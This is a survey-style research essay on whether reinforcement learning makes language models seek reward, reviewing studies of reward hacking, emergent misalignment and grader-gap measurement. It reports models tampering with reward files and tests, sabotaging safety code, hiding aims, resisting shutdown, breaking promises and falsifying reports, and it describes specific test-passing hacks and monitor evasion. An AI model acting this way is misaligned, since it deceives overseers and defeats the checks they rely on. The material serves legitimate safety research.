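Much of this debate is about what reward does to a model. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that reward selects for "playing the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward. She imagined a company that trains a powerful model on a wide range of tasks with human feedback and takes only the obvious safety measures. The people giving feedback have mistaken beliefs and limited time, so on many occasions a model that tells them what they want to hear would earn more reward than one that is always honest.

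Punishing the deception that people catch doesn't solve this, because it also fits the lesson "deceive people only when they won't notice". Automated monitors have the same weakness, and Baum concludes from it that more training under a safe method should result in more safety, which is a demanding standard. Cotra's claim, though, is limited by its title to what happens without specific countermeasures, and she did not argue that nobody could find any.

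John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, expects models to end up aimed at the rating process itself. The ratings come from that process, quirks included, so wherever it departs from what people want, the process is the better predictor of the score. A large enough dataset will contain such cases, and a capable enough model will find them. The model doesn't need to want a high score in any rich sense, as long as training keeps moving its behaviour closer to what the raters rate highly.

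Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that such arguments misdescribe what reward does. His view, set out in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming its goal. The basic update in many reinforcement learning methods makes this easier to see. If a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the parameters change by

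Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where η sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more probable. The reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly the update reinforces what the model did, and the model need not observe it, represent it or care about it.

One of Turner's examples is a trash-collecting agent that learns to run a particular grabbing routine when its trash detector responds near the centre of its field of view. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes this example to illustrate a cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. Reward strengthened the agent's habit, but trash triggers it, so nothing in the habit would make the agent press a button that delivered reward directly.

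The update rule can still produce a model that thinks about reward, because it also reinforces any reasoning the model wrote out before it acted. Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a coding agent considers what the grader will accept, and that these attempts score 0.9 on average while the others score 0.8. Many methods subtract the overall average, here 0.801, before they update the model, which leaves an average of +0.099 for the attempts that consider the grader and −0.001 for the others. The agent therefore becomes more inclined to think about the grader, even though reward is only a multiplier in the update.

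Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, and the selection argument explains how it could. *Physics of RL*, an essay that analyses reward-seeking with a mathematical toy model, accepts both points. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every situation in training and never represent reward, however long the training lasts. But the essay points out that reward-seeking reasoning has already appeared in real training without anyone planting it. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during a training run of o3, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3.

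Betley suggests that a vocabulary of cognitive patterns may serve alignment research better than the current one, because it is closer to what training changes. Instead of asking "does the model want reward?", researchers can ask how often a pattern of thinking about the grader is active, in which contexts, and how much it changes the model's actions. A model could have Turner's habits in ordinary conversation and play Cotra's training game in long coding tasks.

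Knowing whether a model seeks reward doesn't settle whether it behaves well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The assistant might seize control of the reward signal, suggest sensible exercise, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. In the last case it pursues the measurements without thinking about reward, so Turner could be right about its motives and the outcome would still be terrible. The essay's author replied that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly well in a new situation if it asks itself what a good reward model would reward there.

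### How varied training changes the balance

Developers train language models on many kinds of task. A habit that works on one kind may be useless on another, so training most consistently reinforces patterns that work on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses this intuition to hypothesize that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

The essay divides a model's attempts in each training environment into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let p be the share that do, S their average reward and L the average reward of the rest. The model's expected reward is

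R = p·S + (1 − p)·L.

S is the reward-seeking skill. L is the local skill, which consists of habits that earn reward in this environment without necessarily helping elsewhere. If training adjusts the log-odds z of reward-seeking so as to increase R, the push on z is

dR/dz = p(1 − p)(S − L).

Reward-seeking grows as long as S is greater than L, but a rare pattern grows very slowly because the push is proportional to p when p is small. In Hochberg's replicator equation, by contrast, a rare action's log-odds rise as fast as a common one's. Both skills also improve with practice, at a rate the essay calls "learnability". Reward-seeking can therefore win in a single environment either by having an early lead that the local skill doesn't close in time, or by starting level and improving faster.

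Training in one environment is usually not enough for reward-seeking to take over. Suppose reward-seeking occurs in 0.1% of attempts and always earns a reward of 0.8, while local habits start at 0.5 and improve with practice at the same learning rate. By the time the local habits also earn 0.8, reward-seeking still occurs in only about 0.1% of attempts, and it no longer has an advantage.

Now suppose there are many such environments. Local habits have to be learned separately in each, but the tendency to think about the grader carries over completely, so training in every environment strengthens it. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, it takes about 1,200 environments for it to make up half of all attempts before the local habits catch up. If it starts at 1%, roughly 130 are enough. So when reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it takes about ten times as many environments to reach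 half of all attempts. *Physics of RL* finds a relation of this general form, an approximately straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, and calls the required number of environments the critical diversity. The essay found the same qualitative behaviour in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in similarity to each other.

These results hold only if reward-seeking brings a higher average reward at the start and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that every attempt relies purely on reward-seeking or purely on local skills, and that skill at ordinary work doesn't help a reward-seeker. The last assumption is clearly unrealistic, since an agent that wants a high score on a coding task benefits from knowing how to code. The author expects that correcting it would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

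A commenter on the essay argued that the same correction could also work against reward-seeking. If thinking about the grader only relies on local skill and adds little, it uses computation for little benefit, and a model would do better to improve the skill itself. Another objection is that other patterns also transfer. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. A reader who otherwise liked the essay's model commented that motives specific to a context may make the best strategies there more obvious and so easier to learn.

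Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to replace mostly qualitative arguments about motives with quantities that researchers can compare and test, and then to find interventions that remove the pressure at its source. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

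Fixing the amount of computation makes the effect of variety easier to isolate. If a developer divides the same amount of training among ten times as many environments, each gets a tenth as much. Habits that work in only one environment then get less practice, while a strategy that works in all of them gets as much as before. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the decomposition on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models, so it is better supported than the earlier toy model. But a framework can match the measured spread of traits well without showing that reward-seeking will win in a particular company's training, which depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start, how much more reward it earns and how well it transfers there.

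Ngo had concluded, more hopefully, that training on many kinds of instruction would teach a model to follow instructions in general. That policy also works across environments, so variety doesn't by itself favour either of the two broad policies. It does count against narrow habits, such as hard-coding the answers to tests.

The accuracy of the grading could decide whether training finds a policy of following instructions or one of seeking reward. Suppose following instructions scores 0.8 on average in every environment, and reward-seeking scores the same except in 5% of them, where flawed grading gives it 0.2 more. Reward-seeking then has an average advantage of only 0.01. If both policies transfer equally well, adding more environments of the same quality doesn't change this advantage, but correcting the flawed 5% removes it. Adding environments with new kinds of flaw makes things worse,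 because a model can learn one trick for one flaw, but a policy of working out what each grader will accept has much more to gain when there are a hundred different flaws.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing these ideas on small language models, since examining each assumption separately in an ordinary training run would be practically impossible. Researchers would choose environments in which thinking about the grader helps, and first train the model on examples of such thinking so that it is common enough to study. They would then train the model on each environment alone and check whether reward-seeking spreads faster where its advantage is larger. Finally, they would train on increasingly large sets of environments. If the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should need less of the initial training to take over as the number of environments grows.

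## Experiments on whether rewarded cheating spreads

When training rewards one way of cheating, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. It is harder to predict whether the model also becomes more likely to cheat in situations where cheating takes quite different actions. This matters because, as *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* points out, hacks that do little harm in training could lead to hacks that do serious harm later. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy can transfer between tasks.

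Training that rewards cheating could have at least three effects. The model may learn to cheat only in tasks like the ones it trained on. It may learn to corrupt measurements wherever that increases its reward. Or the training may change its persona, the character it plays in its answers. A model that has learned to play a cheat may also do other things that a dishonest character would do.

| Situation after training | Local habit | Second hump | Changed persona |
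|---|---|---|---|
| New task with a familiar flaw | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| New task that needs a new way of cheating | Behaves as before | Cheats if it pays | Often cheats |
| Conversation with no score at stake | Behaves as before | Has no reason to misbehave | Misbehaves more often |

### From flattery to editing a reward function

In an early test of this kind, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained a model from its Claude 2 generation in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete. The final environment was used only for testing. There, the user asked how many training steps had taken place, and the model had access to a file that appeared to compute its reward.

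The model changed the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, it also altered a test that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very probably below 0.003%. Further training towards helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

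The setup made tampering easier to find than in ordinary use. Anthropic told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its plans, and many of the earlier environments were designed to reward dishonesty.

People who read the published samples raised a more basic objection. The reward file contained a function that always returned −10, which would be useless in a real training system. One critic, who read about 32 samples, found that the model usually treated this as a bug and tried to fix it, often telling the user what it had changed. Another reader classified 25 samples. The motive seemed malign in 14, but only six showed both a fairly clearly malign motive and a change hidden from the user. This reader advised cutting the reported rate to between a quarter and a half of its value.

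One researcher replied that the user had only asked for a number, so editing the reward file and its test was objectionable whatever the motive. But the team agreed that it had left out too much about the model's reasoning, and said it would add that some transcripts looked benign or confused.

Even a quarter of the reported rate, about 0.034%, is more than ten times the likely maximum for the model trained only to be helpful. Something therefore carried over from the earlier environments, but the model did not move to the second hump. A policy there would tamper whenever it expected to gain, and this model did not tamper with its reward in more than 99.8% of trials. A weak habit of editing any file that seems to be in the way would explain the result about as well.

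A rare behaviour can still matter if training later rewards it. At a rate of 0.14%, a million attempts would include about 1,400 cases that training could reinforce.

### Harmless hacks and harmful answers

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless cheating can have wider effects. Taylor and colleagues wrote over a thousand examples in which the prompt reveals a flawed grading method and the answer exploits it. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three smaller models to imitate these examples. In one task, described by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the grader scores a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful".

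The trained models also exploited graders in new settings. They preferred graders who knew less when given a choice, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high reward. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down.

The preference for ignorant graders fits the second hump, because it helps a model score well by a method that was not in its training examples. The other behaviour fits a changed persona better. No grader had rewarded praise for dictatorship, but a character who cheats might well be bad in other ways.

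The main limitation is that the experiment trained models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The models copied finished examples of cheating and never had to find a hack by trial and error, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often ordinary training would teach a model to hack.

A commenter also pointed out that in every example the right response was to do what the scorer rewarded, so the data cannot show which feature of the examples caused the wider change. The commenter proposed pairing each task that rewards a certain word with one that rewards avoiding it, while keeping the user's intention the same. A model that had only learned to fill its answers with keywords would then lose points on half the tasks. The commenter thought there was probably a low chance that the wider effects would disappear under this control, but would find the results much more convincing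 if the effects remained.

### What spread from production coding tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used a setup closer to how companies train their models. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these hacks. One hack stopped the test program early with an exit code that means success. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so every equality check in the tests passed.

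The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also changed in other situations. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with malicious users. In a test where it worked as a coding agent on software for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

The wider misbehaviour had earned no reward in training, so a changed persona explains it better than a policy of maximising measurements does. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of character, some more likely to cheat than others. Suppose a model starts with a 1% weight on a rule-breaking character, who cheats half the time, and a 99% weight on an honest one, who cheats 1% of the time. If it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, one example of itself cheating raises the weight on the rule-breaker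 to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. An honest character might also use a hack that the prompt permits, which may be why the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared with "inoculation prompting", where training prompts present hacking as acceptable.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through many steps.

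Behaving well everywhere and behaving well only in chats earn the same reward on chat prompts, so the safety training did not favour one over the other. The model was also already misbehaving as an agent when the safety training began. Training on chats changes the computation the model uses on chat prompts, and it changes the model's behaviour as an agent only to the extent that the model uses the same computation there. More varied safety training was effective, which supports this explanation.

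How far these results apply to ordinary training depends partly on how much help the model had in finding hacks. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes attempts to teach hacking by reinforcement learning alone, mainly to the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen 3. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts told them to look for hacks. The group tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, different mixtures of flaws and different training settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model might therefore not have learned to cheat without information about hacks, though larger models may not need this help.

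It is less clear whether the wider misbehaviour also depends on this information. The title of a 2026 report by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting*, suggests that models can learn to hack without becoming broadly malicious. But an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rewarded cheating can therefore change a model's persona, but does not always do so.

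### Faulty tests that reward honest mistakes

In all these experiments, the rewarded behaviour was recognisably cheating. Ordinary test suites also reward honest mistakes when they accept wrong programs. An earlier audit of two public sets of coding tasks found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined what such errors do to a model. It compared two versions of training on 250 short programming tasks, which differed only in the tests that programs had to pass to be rewarded. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a different set with about 105 per task. Both started from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and each ran five times for 400 steps. Two other small models later went through the same comparison. The study was preregistered, meaning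 that its main predictions and methods of analysis were recorded before the data existed.

The weak tests rewarded many wrong programs. Of 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the additional ones, 47.57% contained real errors. Most of the other failures came from faults or differences in the tests. For the two other models, the shares with real errors were 45.37% and 62.78%.

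Even so, the model trained with more tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks, and the preregistered analysis found that the difference was probably no more than 0.75 points.

The study's explanation is that training reinforced mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to look for weaknesses in the tests. Suppose a model solves a task correctly in 40% of attempts, writes a wrong program that passes the tests in 10%, and fails in the other 50%. If training eliminates the failures and increases everything that passes in proportion, 80% of attempts will be correct and 20% will be wrong programs that pass. The wrong programs are twice as common as before, but they still make up a fifth of all passes. If the model were learning to exploit the tests, that fraction would rise.

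Wrong passes were at their long-run level within the first few training steps, and they still did not increase when the researchers doubled the length of training. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest group of errors, the researchers examined 55 different wrong programs and found no signs of deliberate hacking.

This result concerns a local habit of making certain mistakes, with no sign of a move to the second hump or a changed persona. The evidence for selection was exploratory because the researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data. The preregistered result was the small effect on new tasks. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the tasks were short. A more capable model could notice that three tests leave room for cheating, but these models showed no sign of noticing this.

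This result may differ from MacDiarmid and colleagues' because of how the model interprets the rewarded behaviour. A program with an honest mistake looks like any other attempt to solve the task, so rewarding it does not push the model towards the persona of a cheat. Stopping the test program early is hard to mistake for an honest attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* mentions this possible explanation but does not test it.

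The weak tests were fairly easy to detect. Before training, the researchers took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

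Many developers train models to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution, and to behave as a consistent character. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether this character persists when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, and five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two are easy to measure because the original model has neither preference.

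Three versions of the constitution differed in how they justified the rules. One gave no reason, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from the interests of America. The model was trained first on synthetic documents about its constitution, then on examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with another model as the judge.

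The next stage rewarded the model for breaking a rule. In one experiment, it earned reward for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as mathematics problems. It still had to refuse the same requests when they were written in plain language.

| Model and reward | Harmful answers after 60 steps | Harmful answers after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | About the same as the character-trained models |
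| Character-trained models | 60% | About the same as the original model |
| Character-trained models, with some reward still given for following the constitution | Lower than without it | 65% |

Before this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests. The character training therefore slowed the change but did not prevent it. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm took about as long to change, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

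Character training did change how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One model described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". Another decided that advice on using stolen credit cards was acceptable because the crime was not violent. Reminding the models of their constitution still left their refusal rate far below its earlier level.

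The second experiment rewarded cheating in coding environments, where the models used tools over several steps. The researchers then measured cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution did not reduce their cheating, even though some of those questions were about not gaming a measure.

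But the character still had some effect outside coding. On text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model, even after both had learned to cheat on code. Their preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, while their preference for America often weakened. Neither form of training produced much of the egregious misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw.

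After learning to cheat on code, all the models took harmful actions slightly more often in a test of agentic behaviour. One character-trained model also lied more often, but ordinary training on software faults, without deliberately hackable tasks, had the same effect. A change after training on cheating may therefore come from the additional training and not from the cheating.

The models' cheating increased mainly in tasks like the ones that rewarded it, with a few side effects, so they did not learn a general policy of corrupting measurements. Their earlier character partly survived, and they didn't adopt a clearly malicious persona. They constantly produced arguments for why the rules did not apply, which suggests that they still represented the rules but had learned to interpret them more narrowly.

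This is only partly reassuring, because the cheating could become harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues used three Claude models to monitor transcripts for hacks, each set to raise false alarms on 2% of honest transcripts. On one of the two sets of coding tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, probably because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where hacks are harder to recognise. In a related experiment by Colognese and Ward, models that learned to cheat despite having an anti-cheating character left the hack out of their reasoning more often.

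The reasons given for the rules made little difference, but each constitution had only one character-training run, so small differences could be due to chance. The experiment used one model, and every coding environment rewarded hacking. In real training only some tasks are hackable, so honest work would earn reward more often.

### Cheating that spreads without training

A model can also pick up cheating from its context, without any change to its parameters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted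 cheat, 94% cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even if the label said "rejected". After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The effect also carried over to a new problem. Vaid gave agents an empty record and a problem they had not seen before. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. The agents were doing more than copying a particular solution, because the new problem needed a new submission. They may have inferred from the accepted cheat what kind of work was normal or permitted in the team.

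The cheating in Vaid's result is best understood as a habit that depends on context, because the agents' parameters stayed the same and many of them rarely cheated when they worked alone. The result also makes training experiments harder to interpret. If an agent's record of earlier work contains cheating, some of its later cheating may be a response to that record instead of a lasting change in its policy. Starting each test with a clean record would remove this effect.

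### How often the newest models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models from several developers that exploited faults in METR's scoring code or interfered with the task setup. The models understood that users did not want this, and rejected cheating when METR asked them about it. By late 2026, the best models cheated very rarely in some tests, but rates still varied greatly between models.

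In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines four of the tracker's figures with four that InternetUA reported from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
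| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Its broad definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An agent could do this out of carelessness, without trying to raise its score.

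Cheating rates are much higher in other tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, the security researcher Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined all 1,518 transcripts. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. All but one of the models cheated, some by searching the internet for published solutions and others by reading the answers from the test system's files.

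The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating. In four models, stricter instructions increased cheating. The models also searched the web less and probed the test system more, so banning one method partly shifted cheating to another.

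The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in all of its capability evaluations. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's figures, because every model could cheat at least once even at a rate below 1%.

Developers also report improvements. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. The flags included other kinds of misbehaviour as well as reward hacking.

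Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had the same rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable's average came almost entirely from two environments, and its rate was close to zero in nearly all the others.

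In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a sentence to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss. The model described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's warnings for false alarms. These experiments were quick and tentative, and lower cheating rates alone do not show whether the newest models have better motives.

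## Tests that separate the two when behaviour looks the same

A model that rarely cheats in tests may be honest, or it may expect its graders to look for cheating. Good scores are weak evidence of which explanation is right, because both predict them. Suppose an honest model passes a test 99% of the time and a model that seeks approval passes it 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one pass multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and even a hundred independent passes multiply them by less than 3. If the honest model passed 95% of the time and the approval-seeking model 20%, a single pass would multiply the odds by 4.75.

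Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this misses some cases. Højmark and colleagues gave two versions of o3, from different stages of training, tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and its written reasoning often doesn't clearly lead to its action. Researchers have therefore tried changing what a model believes about its grader and examining the computation inside the model.

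### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A coding agent might write code in a certain style because users like it or because it is trying to please the grader. A new belief about what the grader likes should change the agent's style only in the second case. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the size of this change.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt. But the preferences in these experiments are false and often implausible, so a model might not believe them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that present a claim as fact. It has four steps:

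1. The researchers write a description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model extracts separate facts from the description.
3. The same language model expands these facts into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. The researchers train the model under test to predict the text of the documents, much as it learned from ordinary writing in pretraining.

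The documents describe what graders and people want, but never how AI models respond, because the model under test might simply copy the response.

The first experiments used three choices of Python coding style that have no right answer. One was whether to use single or double quotation marks. Another was whether to build a list with a comprehension, which is one compact expression, or with a longer loop.

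Teaching a model one new belief gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that graders reward comprehensions may conclude that users want them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it began using comprehensions.

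The solution was to set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f),

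where R is the share of answers with feature f. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and a model that never changes its style has a gap of zero.

Percentages have little room to move near 0% or 100%, so the researchers average their results in log-odds, where a share p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as one from 98% to about 98.7%.

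They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership (representing the developer), and an invented European law on code style. They expected models to care least about the law and used it as a control.

### Checks on models with known aims

A large gap is informative only if the method can identify an aim that researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. On comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing copy favoured graders over users by 81 points.

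The results were less clear on the three other sets of coding tasks, where the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this copy had not learned its aim well, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders. Its gaps still moved towards users compared with the original model, so the method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party the model ultimately serves.

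A more independent check used Redwood Research's two models that had learned to modify test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap on comprehensions in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The larger rise for gpt-oss-120b matches Redwood's impression that this model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

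The invented documents never mentioned test files or other exploits, so the larger gaps are evidence that the models had learned something broader than a habit of editing tests, at least in coding. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, cheating increased mainly in tasks similar to those where it had been rewarded. A model could become more attentive to graders in general and still cheat only in tasks where it has learned how.

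### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each version needed 36 copies, one for every combination of the six possible pairs of four parties, three style choices and two directions, which made 144 copies in total.

Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply become more willing to follow whatever the documents described, those gaps should have grown too. The grader's advantage grew most clearly on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises. The increase was smaller and less certain on tasks with a moral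 dilemma and on programming exercises the model solved as an agent.

Højmark and colleagues then used the method to test whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without it.

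| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had learned anything from the documents, so that figure does not mean they made it less honest. The rate changed much more when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, falling to 9%. The early version became more honest with either set of documents, which the researchers suspect was a general effect of reading so much about honesty and promises.

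In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the task, and it broke the promise. In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

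These results show why a good score on an honesty test can mislead a developer who sees the model's behaviour under only one condition. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty earned reward, but only 13% of the time when it believed the opposite.

### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence of an increase comes from one training run of one model family. The versions had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long research projects where a failure could do the most damage.

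The method also compares only the parties that the researchers chose. A model might follow the grader over users and leadership but give even more weight to something the comparison left out, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models. If one party's documents are more convincing than another's, the gap will be biased, but that bias can't easily explain a change between versions that learned from the same documents. The researchers also considered whether later versions were just better at absorbing or remembering the documents, and concluded that this didn't adequately explain the increase.

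A small or zero gap on a new model would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the results became reliable, and models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some of the coding tasks. The researchers also assume that fine-tuning changes nothing important except the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models' behaviour before and after it on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

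The gap doesn't show why a model wants approval, so it can't distinguish a schemer from a model that wants high scores for their own sake.

### Honest tests

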